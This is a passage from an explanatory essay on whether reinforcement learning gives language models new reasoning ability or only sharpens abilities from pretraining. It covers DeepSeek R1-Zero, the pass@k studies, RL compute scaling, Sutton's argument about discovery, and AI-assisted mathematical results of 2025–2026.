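DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to V3-Base, without the supervised stage. The model wrote 16 answers to each question and received rewards for correct results and for separating its reasoning from its answer in the required format. Over 10,400 steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking a majority vote over several answers raised its accuracy to 86.7 per cent.

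The answers also grew much longer, although nobody had told the model to think longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek takes this as evidence that, through RL, the model had developed the habit of re-examining its work.

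The habit probably came at least partly from the pretraining data. DeepSeek acknowledges that this data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including written-out reasoning, and that some web pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero had no supervised stage, but it had already learned to predict many examples of people and machines solving problems.

An untrained network could hardly have learned anything from DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run. Suppose the shortest acceptable answer requires ten particular tokens, and the network picks each at random from 100,000. It would succeed once in $10^{50}$ attempts, while the whole run used about 5 million. Every group would contain only failures, so every advantage would be zero and the network would never change. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity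 in LLMs*, give the huge number of possible texts as the main difference from Go and Atari, where a program can start from random play. With language, RL needs pretraining to find any rewards at all.

### What the supervised examples changed

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make the released model, R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and alternated between training on examples and training with rewards. The first few thousand examples came from R1-Zero's correct answers, which people and V3 rewrote in a more natural style. The table gives percentage scores on AIME 2024, on a test of following instructions, and on a comparison of general replies with another model's.

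| Model or stage | AIME 2024 | Instructions | General replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| V3-Base after a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Then RL, mainly on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| V3-Base after 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Then RL with both kinds of reward (R1) | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

Training V3-Base to imitate only a few thousand examples raised its AIME score from about 16 per cent to 59, although those examples existed only because RL had first produced a model that could write them. DeepSeek argues that human-written answers can hold a model back because they often leave out checking and false starts. This view is close to Sutton's, and some of DeepSeek's results fit it. R1-Zero scored 88.1 per cent on a Chinese mathematics competition, compared with 78.8 for R1, and also did better on graduate-level science questions.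 But R1 was much better at everything that depends on what people want from a reply.

### Does RL add ability or bring it out?

A rise from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent could mean that the model learned to solve new problems. It could also mean that the model could already solve them once in a while and now does so reliably. To tell these apart, researchers let a model try each problem many times. Pass@k is the share of problems that it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. For a single problem, they usually collect $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate

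$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the $n$ include a correct one. For the eight answers above, two of them correct, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is $1 - 15/70$, or 0.79.

Which of two models ranks higher can depend on how many attempts they are allowed. Suppose one model solves each of ten problems in 2 per cent of attempts, while another always solves seven and never solves the other three. The first model scores 2 per cent on pass@1 and 99 per cent on pass@256, while the second scores 70 per cent on both.

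Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions of the same models on mathematics, code and questions about images. The RL-trained versions scored higher at small $k$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew. In their most detailed analysis of training, Yue and colleagues applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-7B with 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

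| RL steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On AIME 2024, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, and the base model had solved all of those too. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made correct solutions more likely without teaching new ways to reason.

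With hundreds of attempts, a model can also reach the correct number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems. In GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it got right. In AIME, it had valid solutions for 5 of 6. Results were similar for code, where guessing is nearly impossible because a program has to pass every test. The researchers also claim that the base model already contained all the reasoning of the RL-trained model, but this has less support. They based it partly on the probability the base model assigned to the RL-trained model's answers, which they measured on only two AIME problems.

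Training a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning did raise the whole curve, so that it beat its base model at every $k$. Sutton regards imitation as a dead end because the learner can't surpass its teacher, but here R1 could do things that the learner couldn't. The question then becomes how R1 acquired its ability, and part of it came from RL.

### Does longer training change the result?

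Researchers at Nvidia argued in 2025 that Yue and colleagues' 450 steps of training were too few. They trained ProRL for much longer on a wider mixture of problems and reported that pass@k kept improving. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes similar prolonged training on a model of 1.5 billion parameters. When progress stalled, the researchers replaced the reference copy with the current model, which reset the penalty for moving away from the reference to zero.

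The resulting model improved in mathematics, code and logic puzzles. Part of the improvement was superficial, because the original model had failed even simple algebra and arithmetic puzzles by formatting its answers incorrectly. Formatting is easy to learn, so a large gain on such a puzzle may be weak evidence of better reasoning.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) explains how both sides could be right. It tracks individual problems through training, not just the total score. After RL, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. But it also lost the ability to solve others, and as training went on these losses outnumbered the gains, so the overall score did not show the gains. Restricting the updates to the hardest problems, those with no success in eight attempts, raised pass@256 above the base model's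 on difficult benchmarks, while updates from easier problems could lower it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL with a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can extend a model's reasoning beyond the base model's.

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published test, which applied RL to a trillion-parameter model without any human-written solutions, much as DeepSeek had done. Early in training, pass@1024 and pass@1 rose together. Then pass@1024 levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. Tang and colleagues call these phases discovery and sharpening. They also call the knowledge from pretraining "a rigid upper bound", because they argue that RL can't supply a mathematical concept that the pretraining data lacked. That claim goes further than their experiment, which shows a plateau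 under one training recipe with answers of limited length.

Longer training with reinforcement learning reliably improves a model's first answer, but it doesn't by itself widen the range of problems the model can solve. In ordinary training runs on mathematics problems, that range tends to level off or shrink. The exceptions used more varied problems or concentrated on ones the model almost always failed.

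### Do harder tasks change it?

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B with RL on 48,000 mathematics problems and allowed up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. Like Yue and colleagues, they usually found that RL raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, RL raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and its pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. Qwen's RL training had covered only mathematics, so the improvement carried over to a different kind of task.

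Small changes in the set-up could reverse the effect. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training did so for its coverage of programming-contest problems. On AIME 2025, the same mathematics training widened coverage for one of the two models and narrowed it for the other.

RL may be better suited to tasks that require a series of actions than to those that require a single answer. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model that could search a small collection of documents. RL made no difference on pure reasoning problems. When each search depended on the result of the last, RL widened the range of questions the model could answer (a net score of +4), while supervised training on matched data narrowed it (−4). The experiment was small, with 200 training problems and only ten paragraphs to search, but the result fits Sutton's view that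 an agent benefits from seeing the results of its own actions.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar consensus that RL mostly helps a model select good answers on tasks where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour on tasks near the limit of the base model's ability.

### What would count as a new ability?

The dispute is partly about what counts as a "new" ability. A language model gives every possible token a nonzero probability, so in principle any model, even an untrained one, could write any proof. Yue and colleagues note that when the number of attempts, $k$, is very large, even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. Saying that a base model already had an ability therefore means little without a limit on $k$.

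Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts. Its chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) is about 1 per cent, and a researcher would probably record a failure. If RL raises the success rate to one in 100, pass@1024 is almost 100 per cent. RL has only made an existing solution a thousand times more likely, but for anyone using the model, the problem is now solvable in practice. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing how often a model picks each strategy can widen or narrow coverage in this way, even if the model gains no new strategy.

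They also compared the strategies directly, using 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the RL-trained model on each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7 per cent of the RL-trained model's answers used a strategy that none of the base model's 16 answers had used. In one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions in a text, while 11 of the 16 answers after RL used a much faster binary search. Binary search is a standard method that was surely in the base model's pretraining data. RL taught the model when to use it, which is useful but far from inventing a new method.

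The result also depends on how researchers test the original model. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) examined a model that already had a mode for long reasoning. Without further training, the model solved 25.8 per cent of mathematics problems at the first attempt with that mode off and 61.4 per cent with it on. 100 steps of RL seemed to improve pass@256, but most of that gain disappeared when the original model could also use the mode. A gain of 7.2 percentage points in pass@1 remained, and the answers became 25 per cent shorter. Some earlier reports of new abilities may therefore reflect a model learning to write out its reasoning.

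RL can help a model use facts it has already learned, as well as methods. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), models answered trivia questions far more reliably after RL. They had a clear advantage over the original models when both were given up to 64 attempts at each question, but the original models nearly caught up as the number of attempts approached 256. RL could hardly have taught the models who won a particular prize, so it must have made stored facts easier to retrieve.

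This evidence supports LeCun's estimate of where the knowledge comes from, since nearly all the facts and most of the methods seem to come from prediction. It fits less well with his picture of RL as a cherry on the cake, because RL can turn a model that solves one problem in six into one that solves three in four. The experiments don't show how far RL could go with much more computing power. Few of them used models larger than 32 billion parameters, and none included the private systems that proved long-open theorems in 2026.

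### How much computing power goes into RL?

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 101,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H800 chips, and DeepSeek priced that time at $202,000. Pretraining V3, the model R1-Zero was built on, had taken about 2.7 million hours on the same chips by DeepSeek's earlier count, so the reinforcement learning used a little under 4 per cent as much processor time. The whole R1 project took 147,000 hours.

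That share soon grew. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI said it had run RL for its Grok 4 model at the scale of pretraining. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that the budget for the later stages of V3.2's training exceeded 10 per cent of the cost of pretraining. The two reports aren't directly comparable, because xAI described a scale rather than a ratio, and DeepSeek's ratio covers more than RL.

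Whether the spending pays off depends on how performance grows with computing power. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, the study known as ScaleRL, fitted this curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R(C)$ is the share of correct answers after an amount of computing $C$, $R_0$ is the starting level, and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of computing that gets the model halfway from $R_0$ to $A$, and $B$ controls how steep the rise is. A model that starts at 20 per cent, with a ceiling of 60 per cent, a $C_{\text{mid}}$ of 10,000 hours and a $B$ of 1, would reach 24 per cent after 1,000 hours, 40 after 10,000 and 56 after 100,000. Another 900,000 hours would add less than four percentage points.

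Researchers usually describe pretraining with a different curve, a power law, but Khatri and colleagues found that a power law fitted RL less reliably. Their experiments used more than 400,000 hours of processor time, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated. The researchers measured accuracy on 1,000 questions of the same kind as the training questions, so their curve predicts progress on familiar tasks but doesn't show how much the model improves on other kinds.

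Cheng and colleagues tested this by fitting curves to the first 200 steps of RL and then training to step 350, with nearly twice the computing power. The predictions held up well in mathematics but were much less dependable for coding and planning. A run on mathematics alone was still improving steadily with each doubling of computing power, while the run that also included code had begun to level off. In April 2026, Meta reported similarly steady gains for its Muse Spark model. A ceiling applies to a particular model and training recipe, so a flattening curve doesn't prove that RL in general can't bring further gains.

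### Has the age of scaling pretraining ended?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that pretraining as researchers knew it would end. He argued that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet, and he compared its text to fossil fuel, as Patel later did too, borrowing from him. In November 2025 he told Patel that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that the field was returning to an age of research, this time with much bigger computers. He thought that using the same training methods at a hundred times the scale would help but wouldn't transform what models can do.

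Events since then support part of this. The big gains in reasoning came from adding RL, and companies no longer rely on larger pretraining runs alone. But a better pretrained model also makes RL work better. In the ScaleRL experiments, according to the post-training survey, a larger model needed only a sixth as much RL compute to overtake a smaller one. Tang and colleagues compared their trillion-parameter model with a 104-billion-parameter model trained in the same way. The larger model reached 89 per cent on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, and the smaller reached 72 per cent after 5,200.

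The larger models in these comparisons may have differed in more than size. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied pretraining more systematically in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained models of ten sizes with 11 budgets, the largest budget 1,000 times the smallest, and tested them on puzzles whose answers are sequences of moves. At a given size, models with more pretraining also did better after supervised training, so RL started from a stronger model. The models were tiny by commercial standards, and the results don't show whether this trend continues once good text runs short.

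Sutskever's claim therefore holds up if it means that more pretraining isn't enough, but it doesn't follow that RL can replace pretraining. If anything, the gains from RL give companies another reason to improve the pretrained models they start from.

### Rewarding a model for better predictions

Verifiable rewards need questions with known answers, which are scarce compared with ordinary text. Researchers at Microsoft proposed a way around this shortage in a 2025 paper, *Reinforcement Pre-Training*. The model reads part of a text, writes out its reasoning and then guesses the next token. It receives a reward of 1 if its guess matches the text. Any web page can therefore supply rewards without anyone having to write questions.

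Nvidia's RLP, from later that year, gives credit for partial improvement. It rewards the model by how much its reasoning $c_t$ raises the probability of the token $x_t$ that actually comes next:

$$r_t = \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c_t) - \log \bar p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text so far, and $\bar p$ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without reasoning. Suppose the text is "The cup fell onto the stone floor and", and the next word is "broke". If the copy gives "broke" a probability of 0.2, and the model gives it 0.5 after reasoning about what happens when a cup hits stone, the reward is $\log(0.5/0.2)$, or about 0.9. For "Bob's favorite color is", Patel's example of an unpredictable text, reasoning doesn't help, so the reward stays near zero.

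The method takes a lot of computation, because a model that writes 200 tokens of reasoning before each token it predicts has to generate 200 times as much text as it reads. Microsoft's researchers reduced the computation by skipping tokens that a small model could predict easily.

These methods combine the two camps' approaches, because the model acts by generating reasoning and is rewarded for predicting well. Sutton's main objection still applies, because the reward only measures agreement with what a person wrote.

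A simpler way to combine the two is to start ordinary RL earlier. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), researchers took a model from partway through pretraining and trained it on mathematics problems. When the model first trained on written solutions, its pass@32 rose a good deal, then fell slightly during the RL that followed. When RL came first, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. The researchers suspect that there is less pressure on a model to find its own solutions once it has seen written ones. Few experiments have varied the order of the two kinds of learning, and this one suggests that some of the narrowing in other studies comes from the supervised stage before RL.

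Prediction can produce a model that learns from rewards without any RL training for the task. In *Reward Is Enough: LLMs Are In-Context Reinforcement Learners*, Song, Moeini and colleagues repeatedly gave GPT-4.1 the same arithmetic puzzle, along with its earlier attempts and a numerical score for each. Its answers improved from one round to the next, and removing the scores made the results worse on the tasks they studied. The model's parameters never changed, so what it learned from the scores was only in the prompt and would be missing from a new conversation.

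## Can a system trained on human data discover anything new?

In most of the experiments above, RL made a language model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach. They don't settle whether a system trained on human text can find something that no person knew. Sutton addressed this question in *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a speech he recorded for a workshop on science and mathematics in June 2026. He argued that supervised learning, which he takes to include the pretraining of language models, can never produce a discovery by itself.

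### Novel or good, but never both

Sutton began with an old joke about a reviewer who calls a paper novel and good, then adds that the good parts aren't novel and the novel parts aren't good. He thinks this applies to nearly all generative AI, including language models, video generators and even new methods for learning world models. Such a system learns to produce things that resemble its examples, and makes some of its choices at random. Its output is good where it follows the data, because the data came from people or the real world, and anything novel in it comes from chance. Sutton considers this harmless for most uses, since nobody wants a summary to add facts that the document lacks, but devastating for science.

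He defines discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention, which means trying many things, seeing which work and keeping the best. He credits the idea to earlier writers such as the psychologist Donald Campbell and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Evolution works this way, and so do RL, planning and any search that generates candidates and tests them. The variation needn't be completely blind, because a good scientist doesn't pick theories at random, but it isn't discovery if the scientist already knows the answer.

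A generative model produces varied outputs, but according to Sutton, pretraining gives it no way to judge them, so a valuable new idea "flickers away and is lost". When someone asks for twenty pictures and picks the best, that person does the evaluating. A machine can evaluate its own outputs without a person only if it has a clear objective, such as checkmate or a valid proof.

Sutton named several AI systems that meet his standard, including AlphaGo, AlphaZero, DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof, the protein-shape predictor AlphaFold, and Claude Code, a programming agent built on a language model. He also conceded that developers have extended some language models beyond supervised learning, and said the limitation applies to a model only to the extent that it still depends on supervised learning. LeCun's planners also meet the standard, because they sample hundreds of action sequences,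 score the predicted results and keep the best.

### Can one output be both?

The joke depends on reading "based on the data" as "already in the data". Suppose a model has learned addition from worked examples and is asked to add two 12-digit numbers. There are nearly $10^{24}$ such pairs, so almost certainly no document contains the right answer. If the model gets it right, the answer is new and not a lucky guess. Sutton could fairly reply that a sum is too routine to count as a discovery, but then the dispute is about how far an answer must go beyond the data to count as one.

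The speech also contradicts itself slightly. If valuable ideas appear briefly before they are lost, the model must have produced something both new and good. If one in 10,000 of a model's attempted proofs were new and correct, 50,000 attempts would produce about five worth publishing, but nobody would know which five without a way to check them. Sutton has good grounds for saying that a generator can't recognise its own successes without evaluation, but much weaker grounds for saying that it has none.

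### Does recombining old ideas count?

In April 2025, OpenAI's president said that top scientists credited its latest models with good and useful new ideas. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) warned in response that experts might never agree on what counts as a discovery by AI.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) counts recombining known facts as creative, because many human discoveries connected such facts in a way that nobody had recognised. It argues that if a system rediscovers a known law, that law may have been in its training data. The best test it proposes is therefore an unsolved problem, with the human contributions recorded before anyone knows the result.

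Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Variation, Selective Retention*, use a definition from psychology that can be calculated:

$$\text{creativity} = (1-p)\,u\,(1-v)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the same generator would produce the idea again, $u$ is how well the idea works when tested, and $v$ is how strongly existing knowledge already suggested that it would work. An idea with $p = 0.1$, $u = 0.8$ and $v = 0.5$ scores 0.36. A strange idea that fails scores zero, and so does a textbook method that everyone knew would succeed. The formula captures the reviewer's joke well, and it doesn't penalize an idea for having old ingredients. However, $p$ measures only how rare an idea is among the model's own proposals, so a high score doesn't prove that the idea is new to science.

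### Do language models produce ideas that are both?

Xu and colleagues had five language models propose methods for 12 research tasks in biology, spacecraft trajectories, machine learning and neuroscience. Programs then carried out the proposals and scored them. Some prompts described the task in full, and others gave only a vague summary. The most creative 1 per cent of proposals averaged 0.53 for creativity with the vague summaries and 0.46 with the full descriptions. The average proposal was also less obvious with the vague summaries. This fits Sutton's view that discovery needs some blindness. The best proposals were also slightly more useful, but that difference was about as large as the margin of error.

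*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) found that in machine-learning competitions, agents built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, tried more unusual approaches than the human medal winners did. Among the human medallists, novelty scores rose with success, from 0.29 for bronze to 0.74 for gold. The agents' novelty didn't bring comparable results, which the paper calls the "novelty-impact gap".

### Can a predictive model judge its own guesses?

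A system trained on human data can sometimes discover something new. Finding the factors of 391 takes some searching, but a model that guesses 17 and 23 can check the guess by multiplying, which it could have learned from text. If it writes down several guesses, checks each and keeps the one that works, it has carried out all three of Sutton's steps using only what it learned by prediction.

Research ideas are harder to judge. Xu and colleagues asked language models to discard the worst half of a set of proposals before anyone tested them. They also trained a model specially for this job on 40,733 earlier proposals whose results were known, by lowering the loss

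$$L = \sum_{i \in T}\sum_{j \in B} \log\!\big(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\big)$$

where $s$ is the model's score for a proposal, $T$ contains the top 5 per cent of the earlier proposals, and $B$ is a random sample of the rest. The loss falls as the top proposals' scores rise above the others. The trained selector kept 82 per cent of the most useful new proposals, whereas discarding at random would keep 50. Models that had only been prompted to judge did much worse, even when they could see the results of four similar proposals.

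*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a similar weakness on a larger scale. Language models derived ideas from the papers of 6,749 scientists, who then rated the ideas. Automated judges agreed only weakly with the scientists, while a fairly small model trained on the ratings did up to 27 per cent better than the leading models. But the scientists tended to favour ideas that resembled their own, so a model trained on their ratings may learn to reject unusual ideas that are right.

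Xu and colleagues' selector is a problem for Sutton's argument, because it learned by supervised learning and supplies the step he says supervised learning lacks. But its training examples recorded what happened when somebody tried an idea, which most human writing doesn't. His objection applies better to the content of the usual training data than to supervised learning as a method.

### Critics of the definition

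Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University, objected that Sutton's argument works only because it defines language models too narrowly. The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026) makes much the same criticism. Variation, evaluation and retention describe a whole system, and a language model can supply the variation while other parts handle evaluation and retention. Programmers already use models this way in agents that write code, run the tests and revise what failed.

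Sutton partly answers this by conceding that his claim doesn't cover models that have been extended. But companies now train nearly all their leading language models with RL, so the exemption covers most of what people call language models. His claim then applies only to a pretrained model that writes an answer once and stops.

Some researchers on the other side of the debate object that RL with verifiable rewards mostly makes a model's existing solutions more likely, a point raised in the pass@k dispute. On that view, a system needs an outside search to find solutions its model would not normally produce.

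### AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve

AlphaProof, which Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, is one of the better-documented systems on Sutton's list. Its network learned first from code and mathematical text, then from proofs that people had written in Lean, the software that checked all of AlphaProof's own proofs. Another language model translated ordinary mathematics problems into millions of Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these using a search like AlphaZero's, and RL trained it on the results. For the hardest problems, it also generated variants and trained on them before returning to the original.

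At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems after people had translated them into Lean. The solutions were new to AlphaProof, but the problem setters already knew how to solve the problems.

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, looks for results that nobody has. It works in a loop:

1. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic test that scores it.
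2. Gemini language models read some of the best programs so far and propose changes.
3. The test runs each new program and scores it.
4. A database keeps programs that are good or usefully different, and these go into later prompts.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best earlier method for that case needed 49 and dated from 1969. The search kept its successes in a database and never changed the language models' parameters, so the models themselves learned nothing from those successes.

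### Why checking matters so much

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse systems that generate candidates, check them and retrain on those that pass. Suppose a system generates $N$ candidates. Let $M$ be the probability that a candidate is correct and not yet found, and $U$ the probability that it is wrong. If the checker accepts correct candidates with probability $r$ and wrong ones with probability $\delta$, each round adds roughly

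$$N r M \ \text{discoveries and} \ N \delta U \ \text{errors.}$$

Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is a new discovery, 90 per cent are wrong, and the checker accepts every correct candidate. If it also accepts one wrong candidate in 1,000, the system collects nine errors for every discovery. The ratio gets worse over time, because the easy discoveries run out and $M$ shrinks. Lean hardly ever accepts a false proof, which helps explain why mathematics was among the first fields to benefit.

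The paper also gives pretraining a lasting role. If a system retrains only on its accepted results, its early successes become more probable with every round, and it may stop producing the alternatives that would have led to other discoveries. Pulling the model back towards a fixed starting distribution, such as the pretrained model, prevents this. GRPO's penalty for straying from a reference copy has a similar effect. But this can't supply ideas that the starting distribution excluded. For those, Avestimehr and colleagues suggest human guidance or a broader search.

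Discoveries also take more resources as more of them are made. Under a common assumption about how rare the remaining results are, making $D$ discoveries takes resources proportional to $D^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ greater than 1. If $\alpha$ is 2, making ten times as many discoveries takes a hundred times the resources.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Points arranged in a grid give many such pairs, and he conjectured that no other arrangement does much better. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements that do much better than the grid.

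*OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动* (南, 2026) reports that the OpenAI model that disproved an 80-year-old mathematical conjecture tried many directions that looked absurd and eventually combined two distant fields, algebraic number theory and discrete geometry. Even a shortened version of its reasoning runs to more than 75,000 words. OpenAI's researchers said most mathematicians had assumed the conjecture was true and looked for a proof. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems and had criticised OpenAI's earlier claims about them, thought the model succeeded because it persisted with approaches that people would have considered a waste of time. He added that human researchers took part throughout. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, said he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation.

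The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Hulick (2026), in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, accepts the result but describes it as a challenge to how mathematicians check proofs, credit ideas and keep research open. OpenAI's *Milestone* page describes the system only as "an OpenAI model", so it is unclear how much of its ability came from pretraining and how much from RL.

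### Larger results later in 2026

By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns when certain algebraic transformations can be reversed. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. The system's guesses must therefore have been far better than random.

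In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the system still deserves credit for completing a very hard proof, but less for the idea behind it.

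OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many optimisation problems, is harder to dismiss as recombination. Scott Aaronson reported in October that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. OpenAI also proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the work grows with the size of the matrices, is exactly 9/4. According to Andreas Maier, many researchers had expected 2, so a system that only repeated expert opinion would have looked for the wrong answer. Palazzolo reports in *How OpenAI Beat Math* that OpenAI released 722 papers of AI-created solutions at once.

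### Did prediction make these discoveries?

These results show that a system built on human text can discover things that are new and good, but not that prediction alone is enough, because many of them also used RL, large searches or proof checkers. By Sutton's definition, a system that tests its proofs and keeps the valid ones is the same kind of system as AlphaProof.

DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, comes closer to separating the effect of learning to predict from the effect of training with rewards. Its language model had learned to predict code, and it wrote short programs that an evolutionary search scored and kept, much as AlphaEvolve did later. The problem was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions along each dimension, so that no three points lie on a line. FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.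 The search didn't train the model with rewards or change its parameters.

So a discovery needs evaluation, as Sutton says, but RL is only one way to provide it. FunSearch also relied heavily on prediction, because random characters would almost never form a working program.

### What about discoveries outside mathematics?

Sutton told Patel that mathematics is closer to planning than to learning about the physical world. If he is right, even the proofs of 2026 are weak evidence of whether such systems could discover a new drug or a law of nature. A program can check a proof because it already has the rules it needs, but no program has all the rules of a living cell. NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) describes a video Sutton showed of an infant crawling about and examining its toys, as an example of how people generate new knowledge through experience, which language models still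 can't do.

AlphaFold is the most awkward case for Sutton, although he put it on his own list. DeepMind first trained a version on proteins whose structures laboratories had already measured, with each protein's sequence as the input and its structure as the correct answer. It then used that version's more confident predictions for other proteins as extra training examples for the final version. Both steps are supervised learning. Yet AlphaFold often accurately predicted structures that nobody had measured, and it estimated how reliable each part of a prediction was. Sutton could say that it applied a known kind of answer to new cases and that biologists still have to test the important predictions, but then it is hard to see why he counted it as true discovery.

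Accurate predictions don't always come with an explanation. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* discusses an experiment in which researchers trained a model to predict the orbits of planets, then tested whether it had learned the law behind them. It predicted the orbits well, but when they trained it further to predict the forces, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity. Similarly, Kepler's rules gave astronomers before Newton accurate orbits without a theory of gravity.

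Evans also found that models trained to reason explored a wider range of hypotheses than other language models, whose ideas were often nearly the same. Human scientists sometimes propose a null hypothesis, the idea that a suspected effect doesn't exist, but none of the models did so spontaneously. The models were only asked for ideas, and nobody ran experiments to see which ones were true.

Running the experiments is the hard part. Xu and colleagues note that laboratory experiments in biology can take months, so a system that is good at choosing which ones to run would be especially valuable there. But their system learned from 40,733 proposals that programs had already tested. If each test took three months and a laboratory ran them one at a time, collecting that many results would take more than 10,000 years.

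## What does each view predict about future AI, and how have the predictions fared?

The views lead to different predictions about what will limit AI progress. If prediction supplies most of a machine's knowledge, as LeCun believes, developers will need better data, such as video, and representations that leave out irrelevant detail. If learning from reward matters most, as Sutton believes, they will need environments where machines can act, goals that can be checked automatically, and ways for machines to keep learning during use. Many people at the leading labs think pretraining followed by RL is already close to enough. If they are right, progress will depend mainly on computing power and engineering.

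Future events may not clearly show which of these forecasts is right. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: larger models and more data, new paradigms, better coordination among agents, and AI that improves itself. If agents built on language models invented the continual-learning method that Sutton wants, that would support both his claim that the method was missing and the labs' view of how to get it.

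### What language models could never do

In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no language model, not even "GPT-5000", would ever learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because no text explains this. The prediction failed, as chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. A model can infer a fact from many sentences that assume it, even if none of them states it.

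In 2023 he gave a mathematical reason to expect failure. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer off course, independently of the others. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With $e = 0.001$, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 90 per cent of the time, one of 1,000 tokens 37 per cent, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. The formula assumes that a model can't recover from an error, but reasoning models often notice mistakes and try again, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to do. The shortened reasoning behind OpenAI's unit distance result is 75,000 words long. At one token per word, the formula would give the model an even chance of success only if it went wrong less than once in 108,000 tokens. Yet the model explored many directions that failed.

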